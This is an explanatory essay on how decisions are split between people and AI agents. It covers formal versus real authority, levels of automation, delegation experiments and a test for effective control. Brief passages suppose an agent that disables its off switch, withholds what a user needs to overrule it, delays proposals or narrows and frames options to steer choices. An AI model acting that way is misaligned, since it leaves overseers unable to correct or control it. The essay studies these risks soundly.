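# Who decides when people and AI agents decide together: delegation, negotiation and effective control

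## How a decision is divided between a person and an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built on a large language model, that can take actions for a user as well as answer questions. It can write to a hotel, put a meeting in a calendar or pay a deposit. A person who gives an agent a task also gives it part of the decision. The size of that part depends on who draws up the options, who picks one, who carries it out and who checks the result. Economists have long studied how decisions are divided between company owners and managers, and engineers have studied the same division between operators and machines since at least the 1970s.

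An office manager asks an agent to arrange a three-day event for her team of twenty-four. The event should be in May or June, but she hasn't chosen the dates or the hotel. The finance department has set a ceiling of $30,000, but nobody has decided how much of that to spend or on what. The agent can read her calendar and mail, search the web, write to hotels and, if she allows it, pay with the company card. By the end of the week the event has dates, a hotel and a price. Although she asked for all of these, how much she decided depends on what she and the agent each did during the week.

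### What an agent does, and how it gets its user's preferences

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 289 American adults about handing tasks to agents, first defined an agent for all participants as a program that interprets inputs on its own, makes decisions and acts towards goals the user has set. Such an agent works in a loop. Software gives the user's request and a list of tools, such as web search or email, to a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model writes the next step, such as asking a lakeside hotel for its June rates. The software carries out that step and gives the hotel's reply to the model as new text. The loop runs until the task is finished, or until the agent needs an answer from the user or lacks permission for the next step.

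How a decision is divided therefore depends largely on the permissions a person grants the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats each permission, including access to data, the use of tools and the right to act, as a setting that can be increased or reduced. If the manager gives the agent more freedom to act, she has less to review and more can go wrong.

Permissions settle what the agent may do, but to learn what she wants it relies first on her instructions, which are never complete. She won't write that the team hates long coach rides, because everyone in the office knows it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the same hazard between people, where a senior person assumes that a junior one knows more than he does and so specifies too little. The agent can also ask her questions, but these fill only the gaps it has noticed,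 and each one takes some of the time she hoped to save. Finally, the agent can draw on stored history, such as last year's invoices, old emails and its notes from earlier tasks. History takes little effort to use but can mislead. Last year's hotel in the city centre may have been her predecessor's choice, or the only one with rooms left.

It is hard to estimate how many people want an agent to draw on such material. Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents who wanted at least a little automation to describe, in their own words, how a system should do the task in question. In about 16% of the usable answers, respondents wanted the system to adapt to the person's preferences, history or circumstances. That is probably an undercount, because respondents had to bring up preferences unprompted.

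Better records would not close the gap completely. One feature Tomašev and colleagues use to sort tasks is subjectivity, the degree to which success depends on preference rather than fact. Whether a hotel is a good place for this team is a matter of preference, unlike whether it has twenty-four free rooms. They say subjective tasks typically need a person to specify the values and then go through rounds of feedback. The manager may not know that she minds a conference hotel by the motorway until she sees one.

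### Four steps of a decision

It helps to cut the decision into parts. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, did this for organisations and arrived at four steps:

- *Initiation* is the generation of proposals. For the team event, that means a list of hotels and dates.
- *Ratification* is the choice of which proposals to carry out: yes to the lakeside hotel, 9 to 11 June.
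- *Implementation* is the execution of what someone has ratified, here the booking and the deposit.
- *Monitoring* is measuring how well the people who decide and execute have performed, and rewarding them accordingly. The manager checks the confirmation and the bill against what she asked for.

The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, so Fama and Jensen group these steps as "decision management". They call ratification and monitoring together "decision control".

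In "Separation of Ownership and Control", Fama and Jensen wanted to explain how organisations survive when the people who make the decisions do not bear the losses. They argue that such organisations separate management (proposing and executing a decision) from control (approving and checking it), so that nobody has exclusive rights to both over the same decision. A small firm can do without this separation. If one or two people have all the relevant knowledge, it is efficient to let them do all four steps. The firm guards against abuse by making those people its owners, so that an owner who picks a bad hotel bears the loss herself.

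Fama and Jensen wrote about corporations, partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits, but their argument extends rather well to software. If an agent books a bad hotel, it loses nothing, while the company loses the deposit and the manager takes the blame. A small firm can make a person bear the losses from their decisions by making them an owner, but this doesn't work with an agent. Knowledge is also split, since the agent can compare two hundred room rates in minutes, while the manager knows who on the team can't travel on a Friday. This points to an arrangement in which the agent proposes and executes while the manager approves and checks. The part of the argument about rewards fits badly because a bonus means nothing to an agent, though the manager can narrow its permissions or stop using it.

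People do not always settle on that arrangement. In the table, it falls between one in which the agent only advises and one in which the agent acts alone.

| Step | Agent advises | Agent acts after approval | Agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Agent suggests hotels and dates; manager adds her own | Agent, from the manager's request | Agent, from the manager's request |
| Ratification | Manager | Manager | Agent, within limits she set beforehand |
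| Implementation | Manager | Agent | Agent |
| Monitoring | Manager | Manager | Manager, if she looks |

When an agent only advises, the manager makes the booking herself. This is tedious, but it gives her a second chance to check the choice, since she lands on the hotel's own page and may read the cancellation terms there. When the agent books after she approves, the approval is her only chance to check the choice before money is spent. When the agent acts alone, she can only review the booking afterwards, and she can undo a bad choice only while free cancellation lasts.

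This is why it matters whether an action can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or emailing an outsider, than on reversible ones, such as drafting that email. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes a coarser rule based on the activity's risk. A system may decide alone in routine work such as data entry, propose decisions under mandatory human supervision in moderately risky work such as content moderation, and only support a human decision in high-risk work such as controlling a surgical robot.

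No single one of those categories fits the team event, because asking hotels for quotes risks almost nothing and paying a non-refundable deposit risks thousands of dollars. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) offers a finer rule, which assigns authority action by action. A participant may have the right to propose but not to approve, or to execute but not to redirect. The paper is about research laboratories, but the rule applies more generally. The manager could let the agent write to any hotel and hold rooms for two days, and still require her approval for every payment.

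Wheeler and colleagues interpret their survey as showing a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the system does much of the work and the person stays involved or has the final say. The written answers support the first part of that better than the second. Some 66% asked for help, suggestions or work done alongside them, and 48% asked the system to do the task itself or produce the finished result (one answer could count under both). Only about 9% explicitly asked to review, approve or override the system's work. Perhaps people assume they will have the final say and see no need to write it down, or perhaps many of them don't think about it until something goes wrong. We can't tell which from the survey.

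### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles, in which a computer takes over some of the steering and handling of objects from a distant human operator. The report is the source of a ten-step scale known as *levels of automation*. In the version that later writers usually print, the person does everything at the first level. At the second level the computer offers a full set of options, at the third a short list, and at the fourth a single suggestion. At the fifth it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it goes ahead unless the person vetoes in time. At higher levels it acts first and reports afterwards, then reports only if asked, and at the tenth it ignores the person altogether.

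On this scale, the manager's agent is roughly at the fourth level if it recommends one hotel, the fifth if it books after she approves, and the seventh if it books and then tells her. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, still uses the scale's basic idea. It describes authority over decisions as a continuum between people and agents, with approvals, intervention points and monitoring as the usual forms of oversight.

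A single level of automation doesn't clearly fit an agent that can collect every hotel's rates without help but has no right to spend a dollar. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which revised Sheridan's own scale, therefore gives a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The manager's agent would rate high on the first two, somewhere in the middle on the third and low on the last. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) had already provided experimental support for separating functions. It treated generating options, selecting among them and implementing the choice as separate parts of a control task, and found that automating one part did not have the same effect as automating another.

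Even the revised version leaves out who chose the options, which matters a great deal with agents. Two managers could both be on the level where the computer acts only once the person approves. One gives her agent four hotels she has visited and asks it to get the best price. The other types "find us somewhere nice" and receives a single recommendation, picked from perhaps two hundred hotels she never sees. The scale treats them alike because both can veto the booking. But the second manager can only say yes or no to the hotel in front of her. She doesn't know about any better ones, and if she says no, the same agent picks the next proposal.

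The original scale includes levels for how many options the computer shows, but it places them on the same line as the final go-ahead, which treats narrowing the choice as a milder form of making it. For the second manager, the narrowing may have been most of the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority in an organisation while managers keep the formal sign-off. Zheng and colleagues likewise argue that whoever controls which alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. They add that approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks and, in practice, override the recommendation.

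These arguments concern what can happen and don't establish how often it does. For example, a manager who gets one excellent recommendation and accepts it may have lost nothing.

Fama and Jensen's four steps describe this case better than the scale does, because initiation is a separate step and clearly belongs to the agent. Their term "decision control" is less helpful. Both managers have it, since both ratify and monitor, but only one of them had much say in where the team will stay.

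### The question, and the words for it

The second manager has *formal authority*, the recognised right to make or veto a decision. She may lack *effective control*, the ability to make the outcome follow her own judgement, including noticing and changing an outcome that she would reject. The central question is when repeated acceptance of an agent's proposals, or bargaining in which the agent has the stronger position, leaves a person with the right to decide while the system determines the result.

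Evidence on this comes from several fields that use the same words for different things, so some terms need defining. *Delegation* here means letting the system decide without seeing its choice first, as when the manager tells the agent to book whatever hotel it finds best. If she sees the hotel and then accepts it, that is *adoption*. *Compliance* is acting on the system's recommendation, and *reliance* is refraining from checking or acting because the system has raised no alarm. If the agent advises against a hotel because it has no step-free entrance, and she drops it, she complies. If the agent gives no warning and she therefore doesn't look into access, she relies. *Deference* is broader than any of these and means accepting the system's judgement in place of one's own, whether or not one has checked it. *Preference negotiation* is the exchange of proposals, questions and corrections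 by which she and the agent settle what she wants.

A person's *approval rate* is the share of the system's proposals that they accept, which is different from their *catch rate*, the share of bad proposals that they reject or correct. Suppose the agent makes twenty proposals for the event, two of them bad. A manager who rejects one of the bad proposals and accepts everything else has an approval rate of 95% and a catch rate of 50%. A manager who instead rejects one good proposal and accepts everything else, including both bad proposals, has the same approval rate but a catch rate of zero.

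## The right to decide and control over the outcome

The office manager has the right to refuse any hotel because her company put her in charge of the event. Her control over the outcome also depends on what she knows when she approves a hotel. In the 1990s, economists modelled this gap between the right to decide and control over the outcome for human subordinates, and writers on AI agents still use their terms.

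### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". They follow the sociologist Max Weber, who noted that officials can control much of a bureaucracy without owning any of it. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over the board, the top executives may control the board, and the executives often approve the projects their divisions propose without much scrutiny. The people above could refuse at every stage, but they usually don't because the people below know more and want roughly the same things.

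In the model, a principal assigns a task and an agent investigates the options. The manager and her AI agent can take these roles. At the start, several hotels look alike to both of them. The best hotel for the manager is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth on average a fraction α of B to her. The closer α is to 1, the better their preferences match. Some hotels are bad enough that neither would pick one at random.

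Both then investigate. The manager learns what every hotel is worth with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns the same with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort. If the manager is informed, she picks her best hotel, whatever the agent proposed. If only the agent is informed, she accepts its proposal, because αB is better than nothing and a random pick could be disastrous. If neither is informed, they book nothing.

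The agent's proposal therefore settles the matter with probability (1 − E)e, which is the agent's real authority. Suppose that e is 0.8 and that the manager, busy with other things, lets E fall from 0.6 to 0.1:

| Result | E = 0.6 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager picks her own best hotel: E | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Agent's proposal goes through: (1 − E)e | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Neither knows enough to book: (1 − E)(1 − e) | 0.08 | 0.18 |

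Her veto is the same in both columns, but it matters much less often in the second. Aghion and Tirole point out that who has formal authority matters only when both sides are informed, because otherwise neither can knowingly overrule the other. With these numbers, both are informed 48% of the time in the first column and 8% in the second.

How much she loses depends on α. If α is 0.9, her expected benefit, E·B + (1 − E)e·αB, falls from about 0.89B to 0.75B. She may accept that loss to avoid spending an afternoon reading hotel reviews. If α is 0.5, her expected benefit falls from 0.76B to 0.46B.

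The model also explains why E might fall without anyone behaving badly. The manager's benefit from investigating a little more is proportional to (1 − αe)B, which is 0.28B when α is 0.9 and e is 0.8. If a better agent raises both numbers to 0.95, the figure drops to about 0.10B, so a sensible manager investigates less. Overload has a similar effect, because a manager with many subordinates has less attention for each.

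Aghion and Tirole think this loss of control also has a benefit, because a subordinate who expects to get his way works harder. In the full model, e therefore rises as E falls, so holding e at 0.8 understates the shift. They conclude that a well-run firm always overloads its superiors somewhat, because this makes their promise not to interfere believable.

### Where an AI agent doesn't fit the model

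The subordinate in the model gets a private benefit from his favourite project, such as perks or a better career, but an AI agent gets neither from a hotel. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) objects more generally that principal-agent theory, the branch of economics the model belongs to, applies only imperfectly to software because it assumes agents who pursue their own utility under a contract. In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most AI agents at the time arguably had no hidden agenda, though poor alignment could still cause problems. They expected this to change once agents act for many different people and organisations whose aims the user doesn't know.

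If agents have aims of their own, their incentive to inform the user matters as well as their incentive to obey. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) made this point about a robot with an off switch. Researchers had already asked whether the robot would disable the switch. Aghion and Tirole's model raises the further question of whether the robot would tell the human what she needs to know to use the switch.

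Most of the arithmetic still holds without such aims, because it depends on α, which can be below 1 even if the agent has no aims at all. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who decides whether to leave a choice to generative AI. Her expected loss from delegating comes partly from the system's bias relative to what would suit the average person, and partly from its failure to tailor the choice to her. The more unusual her preferences, the less likely she is to delegate. For example, a manager with two wheelchair users on her team has reason to be careful about letting an agent book hotels, even if it chooses well for most people.

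The agent's choice may also serve someone else's interests. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an agent has no interest in gathering authority for its own sake, and that the gap between formal and actual control shifts instead to whoever designs and configures the agent. If a travel company supplies the agent and earns commission on bookings, the private benefit in the model goes to the company.

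The part about effort fits less well, because a software agent doesn't search harder when it expects to get its way. Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up authority is therefore much weaker here, and the concern is instead whether the person will make an effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study an organisation that can give a decision to an AI or to a human employee, who needs a reason to learn which option is best. When the organisation wants that effort, it is more likely to give the employee the authority and to invest less in making the AI reliable. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), in an article about the paper, described the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel", which for the office manager would mean a fall in E.

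The model also assumes that the manager learns either everything or nothing, and knows which. In practice, she may read the agent's summary and wrongly believe she is well informed. Aghion and Tirole distinguish "hard" information, which the other side can verify at once, from "soft" information, which amounts to a suggestion. The hotel's cancellation terms are hard information if she opens them. The words "flexible cancellation" in the agent's summary are soft information, and a manager who relies on them is checking the agent's proposal against the agent's claims. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* also considers users who project human tastes, or their own, onto the system. If they overestimate α as a result, they will investigate less than they should.

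Aghion and Tirole assume that nobody can describe the projects in a contract in advance. But the manager can tell the agent that the hotel must have step-free access and be within ninety minutes by train. If the agent obeys, those conditions shape the outcome even if she never examines the proposal, so E can understate her control. The conditions don't help with anything she forgot to mention.

### When handing over the decision pays

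A manager might do better to let an agent decide if it knows more than she does. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating a decision to a better-informed agent with asking for the agent's advice and then deciding oneself. Delegating is better as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the manager's uncertainty. If she only asks for advice, an agent that wants a higher figure than she does has reason to exaggerate. She knows this and discounts what she hears, and much of the agent's knowledge therefore goes unused.

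Suppose the ideal budget for the event could be anything from $10,000 to $30,000, each figure equally likely. The agent knows the ideal but always wants to spend $1,000 more. If the manager hands over the decision, she misses her ideal by $1,000. If she guesses, her best choice is $20,000, which typically misses by about $5,800 (the root mean square). If she asks the agent for advice and then decides herself, she typically misses by about $2,500. This is the result in the textbook version of the problem, where the harm grows with the square of the miss and a self-interested agent can credibly tell her only which of three broad ranges contains the ideal. Guessing would be better than handing over the decision only if the agent wanted to overspend by more than about $5,800.

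Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This result assumes that agents choose their words and proposals to get their own way. If an AI agent reports the ideal budget candidly, the manager can listen, decide for herself and lose only the time it takes. The finding is therefore a weak reason to give up a veto over an AI agent, such as an approval button, at least until there is evidence that the agent tailors its proposals to get past the veto.

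She also has to judge a new agent's bias before she has seen much of its work. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a company headquarters that knows a division manager likes to expand but doesn't know how strongly. Headquarters best protects itself against the worst case by setting his limits as if he had the largest bias it thinks possible, which also covers every smaller bias in the same direction. By the same logic, the office manager would set a new agent's spending cap for the worst overspender she thinks possible. The cap will be too tight if the agent turns out to have little bias. The result also assumes that she knows the direction of the bias, which isn't always obvious with a language model.

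### Control through the choice of options

An informed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model knows the value of every project, whereas the manager who asked for "somewhere nice" sees one hotel out of two hundred. In the model, the side without formal authority chooses which of its findings to pass on. This does little harm to a principal who has done her own research, but it can determine the decision of one who hasn't. Framing can have a similar effect, since the agent can describe the same lakeside hotel as "quiet" or as "fifty minutes from the station".

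In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park traces part of this selection to the company that trained the model. The manager can reword her request and her employer can change the agent's settings, but neither can undo the vendor's training. Park defines the behavioural feasible set as the range of recommendations that a system can still produce under the vendor's constraints. It includes every pattern of recommendations within a certain distance of how often the system recommends each option when the wording is neutral. Distance is measured in nats, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A strong default is much harder to shift. Bringing a system to an even split takes 0.51 nats if it recommends one option 90% of the time, and 1.61 nats if it recommends that option 99% of the time.

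Park tested this with twenty business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a commercially tempting one. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must recommend either halting production or continuing and monitoring. Park put each dilemma to the models fifty times in neutral terms and fifty times under each of three pressures, such as looming bankruptcy. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured caution switched to the other option in most of its answers.

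Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reversed in 20 of 30 eligible cases before being trained as an assistant and in 5 of 57 afterward. Of two small commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 mini reversed in 15 of 60 cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60.

The raw Llama model probably looks more flexible here than it was. In its eligible cases it had favoured caution only 58% of the time on average, so a small shift was enough to count as a reversal. Park also deliberately kept the prompts simple, so the experiment only weakly supports the paper's claim that better prompting can't solve the problem. Some rigidity is also welcome, since few people want a system that recommends running a contaminated production line under shareholder pressure. The gap between the commercial models is more informative, because it suggests that a firm's choice of vendor affects which recommendations its managers are likely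 to see, at least with simple prompts.

In Park's second experiment, which bears more directly on framing, the two Llama versions ranked five groups by priority in general business decisions such as cutting costs. The raw model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. For the trained model, the figures were 28% and 42%. A manager who took such a ranking as a neutral starting point would begin from priorities that the vendor's training had helped set.

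### A test for effective control

A user has effective control to the extent that the outcome would have followed her judgement had she judged differently. We can test this by holding fixed the agent, the information within her reach and the time available, and imagining that she had wanted something else, or that the agent had proposed a hotel she would reject if she looked at it properly. The question is whether she would have noticed and ended up with something better by her own standards.

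*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. A person who wants the sun to rise tomorrow therefore doesn't control the sunrise. Under this definition, control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The manager has to be able to see that the hotel has no lift, decide that this rules it out, and get another hotel booked. She lacks control if any of these steps fails. In Aghion and Tirole's model, her effective control over the choice of hotel is roughly E, her chance of getting her own best hotel when the agent proposes a different one. Effective control is harder to measure outside the model, and experimenters usually have to plant bad proposals to see who catches them.

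Influence is weaker than control. If the manager had typed "a nice place" instead of "somewhere nice", the agent might have found a different hotel. Her wording would then have influenced the outcome, but the outcome would still not have followed her judgement.

Good results don't establish control either. The agent may book the ideal hotel but would have booked it whatever she thought, and a manager in full control can insist on a terrible one. Feeling in control isn't proof of it, since she may feel in charge after pressing "approve" on eleven screens that she didn't read, or feel shut out by an agent that is following her instructions exactly.

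Having a say in a decision is also different from controlling it. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker studied how people settle legal disputes, and separated control over the process from control over the decision. A litigant has *process control* if she can choose what evidence and arguments to put forward. Whoever determines the verdict has *decision control*, a narrower use of the term than Fama and Jensen's, which covers ratification and monitoring. A litigant can have a great deal of process control and no decision control. Similarly, an agent might ask the manager a dozen thoughtful questions about her team and then book the hotel it would have booked anyway. She may still value having been heard.

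### Three hard cases

**The agent is always right.** Suppose the agent makes twenty good proposals and the manager accepts them all. Her approval rate is 100%, and her catch rate is undefined because there were no bad proposals to catch. If she read each proposal and would have refused a bad one, such as a hotel by the motorway, she has effective control. If she approved all twenty from her phone without opening them, she doesn't, although the bookings are the same. She might also know enough to overrule the agent but deliberately leave small matters to it. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, and it is compatible with control as long as she would still step in on important matters. Whether she would keep any of these habits after a year of good proposals is a separate question about repeated deference.

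In this case, the agent offers the manager three hotels, all from the same chain. She compares them carefully and picks the one with the best garden. Her judgement partly determines the outcome, since she would have picked a different hotel if she had cared more about the food, but no preference among the three would have sent the booking to another chain. This fits Chin and colleagues' view that a person can have control at one level and lack it at another. The manager controls which of the chain's hotels the team will stay in, while whoever drew up the list controls which company gets the money.

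This would be true even if the chain's hotels were the best available, though she would then have lost nothing. She could regain control if she knew the list was narrow and was able to widen it. A veto can help. Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed principal can sometimes refuse to approve anything until the agent provides verifiable information that rules out the bad projects. The manager could insist on two quotes from independent hotels before she signs. But she has to suspect a problem first, and a list of three attractive hotels gives her little reason to.

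**She can refuse but has no time to look.** The agent's message arrives at 11:50, the hotel will release the rooms at noon, and the manager is in a meeting. Her refusal would still change the outcome, so a careless version of the counterfactual test would give her control. But she has had no chance to judge this hotel, and a blind refusal would follow her judgement no better than a blind approval. On Aghion and Tirole's account of urgency, the sooner a project loses its value, the less carefully the principal investigates it, and if the manager trusts the agent enough, she will approve without checking at all. Their example is the outside member of a thesis jury who gets involved only once the thesis is finished, and usually has to accept it. Zheng and colleagues warn that people in this position may take the blame for results they couldn't meaningfully control.

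The manager can avoid some of this by acting earlier. If she told the agent last week to hold only rooms with free cancellation, she has still decided part of the outcome, and she can look at the hotel after lunch. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without modelling it formally, that an agent whose project wouldn't suit the principal might delay proposing it to leave less time for overruling. An AI agent might send its message late without this motive, since it may have spent the morning comparing room rates.

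## Delegation: when people hand a decision over

When the office manager delegates the choice of hotel, she loses the chance to catch a mistake before the company pays for it. In exchange, she saves an afternoon, and the agent may choose better than she would have. She can only guess at most of the numbers she needs to judge whether this is a good exchange, but writing them down helps.

### What delegating is worth

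One way to compare the options is by expected value, the average result if the same kind of decision came up many times. In this example, which uses invented figures, the right choice is worth $100 and a wrong one is worth nothing.

If the user decides alone, she is right 80% of the time and spends time worth $5, which leaves $75. The agent is right 88% of the time and takes none of her time. But it sometimes misreads her preferences, which costs her $10 on average. For example, it might book a hotel that meets every condition she wrote down but that her team dislikes. Delegating leaves her with $78, a gain of $3.

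She could also look at the agent's choice before it goes ahead, which strictly speaking makes it adoption. The agent's losses add up to $22, of which $12 comes from wrong choices and $10 from misread preferences. Suppose that a review takes $4 worth of her time:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| User decides alone | 80 − 5 | $75.00 |
| Agent decides, no review | 88 − 10 | $78.00 |
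| User reviews and removes half of the losses | 78 + 11 − 4 | $85.00 |
| User reviews and removes a tenth of the losses | 78 + 2.20 − 4 | $76.20 |

A review is worthwhile only if it removes more than about 18% of the losses (4 divided by 22). The careless review in the last row leaves the user worse off than no review. She may not notice, because she still does better than when she made every choice herself. We need the evidence on repeated deference to estimate how much of the losses people's reviews remove after a long run of good proposals.

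The $10 for misread preferences is an average. A user with unusual tastes might lose $15, and delegating would then be worse than deciding alone. The calculation also counts only results and time, not whether she enjoys deciding, what she learns from it or who takes the blame. With a gap of only $3, any of these could change which option is better.

### An advisor, a coach and a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) offered people the same AI in three roles and recorded how they used it. They recruited 324 people online to trade coloured chips in groups of three, and analysed the 243 whose groups finished the session. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, so two players could both gain from a swap. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such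 as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned larger bonuses for gaining more value.

Every group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. The advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but couldn't change or veto it. The same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, powered all three. Players chose on every turn whether to use the AI, and the others in the group couldn't see whether they had.

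| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Players who used it for at least one proposal | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |
| Share of proposals made with it | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Group's gain compared with no AI | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Average value of accepted trades proposed with AI | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
| Average value of accepted trades proposed without AI | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

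The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI at all. The second row, which Zhu and colleagues call compliance, measures uptake, because a player who used the AI once counts the same as one who used it every time. The fourth row compares the share of the largest possible total gain that each group achieved. Groups without AI had achieved 0.537 of it.

Players often didn't ask the AI for a proposal, and they used the AI even less when answering other people's offers than when making their own. About 71% of those who asked the advisor for a proposal submitted it unchanged. When players changed a proposal, they made the trade smaller in 49% of cases and larger in 37%. The coach had less influence. Only about 31% of players changed their offer after reading its comments, and players kept their original answer to other people's offers 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.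 People proposed trades of about ten chips without AI and twelve or thirteen with it.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that this "human filter" diluted good proposals, and that groups did best with the delegate because nobody could filter its moves. They also suggest that the filter might be useful in a relationship that lasts longer than nine turns, because players can show others that they are fair by offering small, even swaps.

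### Did removing the filter help?

The evidence that groups did better with the delegate is weak. The gain of 0.084 has a p-value of .033, so if the delegate had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But Zhu and colleagues compared three kinds of help with the same baseline, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to work by chance. After a standard correction for this, the p-value is .10. The correction is cautious, so this result doesn't show that the delegate had no effect.

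The baseline is also a problem because the groups without AI come from an earlier experiment. The rules and pay were the same, but players were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

A gain of 0.084 would put the delegate groups at about 0.62, but when Zhu and colleagues simulated games with AI agents in all three seats, the agents reached only 0.595. It would be odd if handing over half of the proposals worked better than handing over every move, so the estimated gain is probably too high, unless the people contributed something the agents lacked.

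The trades also fit the filter explanation poorly. Accepted trades that players proposed with the advisor's help were almost as numerous as the delegate's (158 and 160) and worth almost as much. Players also used the advisor for proposals more often than the delegate. The trades that people proposed without AI were more frequent and more valuable in the delegate games. They account for nearly nine-tenths of the difference in total gains between the two kinds of game, based on the number of trades multiplied by their average value.

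Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved everyone else's offers. But they warn that good bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves when the only alternative was to give up the move. If good AI offers improved everybody's play, players who didn't use the advisor should also have benefited from its offers, but they did no better than the baseline.

Time pressure may explain some of the filtering. A turn lasted 60 seconds, and the AI took about 10 of them to reply. Players with the delegate then had nothing left to do, but players with the advisor or the coach still had to read the reply and decide what to do, so some may have ignored advice because they were in a hurry. A version of the game that stopped the clock while the AI worked would show how much this mattered.

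The estimate for individual players has a different weakness. Players with access to the delegate gained an average of 0.028 more than the baseline of 0.179. Since only 64.6% of them used it for a proposal, Zhu and colleagues divide 0.028 by 0.646 and get 0.043 as the gain from using it. This method is sound when an offer has no effect on people who decline it, but doubtful when players affect one another's results. In the delegate games, players who never used the AI for a proposal ended up with more (0.218) than those who did (0.201). Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their figure mixes the effects of a player's own delegation and other players' delegation. The 0.043 gain also isn't statistically significant, with a p-value of .061 before correction and .18 after.

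The result about preferences is much firmer. More than twice as many players wanted the advisor as wanted the delegate, and the difference is still clearly significant after correction. One player who wanted the advisor liked that "I still have full control", while one who chose the delegate preferred "that someone else make the decision". It is unclear whether the first player's preference left her worse off, because trades made with the advisor turned out well.

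### Why people keep decisions at a cost

In the illustration, a user who would pay more than $3 to make the choice herself is right to keep it. Measuring how much people would pay is hard, because someone who refuses to delegate may just expect a worse result. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the value people place on deciding from the results they expect. They first found the point at which a person was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. At that point, each option amounts to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. They then had the same person value each gamble with no decision attached. Suppose she values the delegation gamble at $12 and the other at $10. Since she was indifferent between delegating and deciding herself, making the decision must have been worth $2 to her.

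A large majority of Bartling and colleagues' subjects valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them. The researchers think this may explain why managers value power and why organisations find it hard to reallocate decision rights.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) tested three motives for valuing the right to decide in France and Japan: desires for independence from other people, for power and for self-reliance. Self-reliance was the only significant motive in both countries. This motive would give people as much reason to keep a decision from an AI agent as from a colleague, whereas a desire for power over others would give them little reason to keep it from an agent. It would take an experiment with agents to confirm this.

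People may also distrust an agent more than its record warrants. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still does better than a person. They called this *algorithm aversion*. In 2018, they found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Zhu and colleagues consider this second finding the simplest explanation of their own results, because players favoured the one kind of help that gave them a proposal to edit.

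Another plausible explanation is that players underestimated the AI. The instructions for the chip game deliberately left out how well it played, so players had to guess. In the illustration, a user who thinks the agent is right 84% of the time, when the true figure is 88%, will expect $74 from it and decide for herself, which is sensible given what she believes. Other research has found that people give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, the opposite of aversion. Wheeler and colleagues, reviewing this work, attribute much of the disagreement to the task, since people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective.

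Even a user who judges the agent correctly can misjudge her own ability. In 2022, Andreas Fügener and three colleagues had people classify images and let them pass any image to an AI. The people didn't benefit from delegating because they couldn't tell which images they were likely to get wrong, and so passed the wrong ones to the AI. Aversion to the AI wasn't the reason. When the AI chose which images to pass to people, the combination did better than the AI alone.

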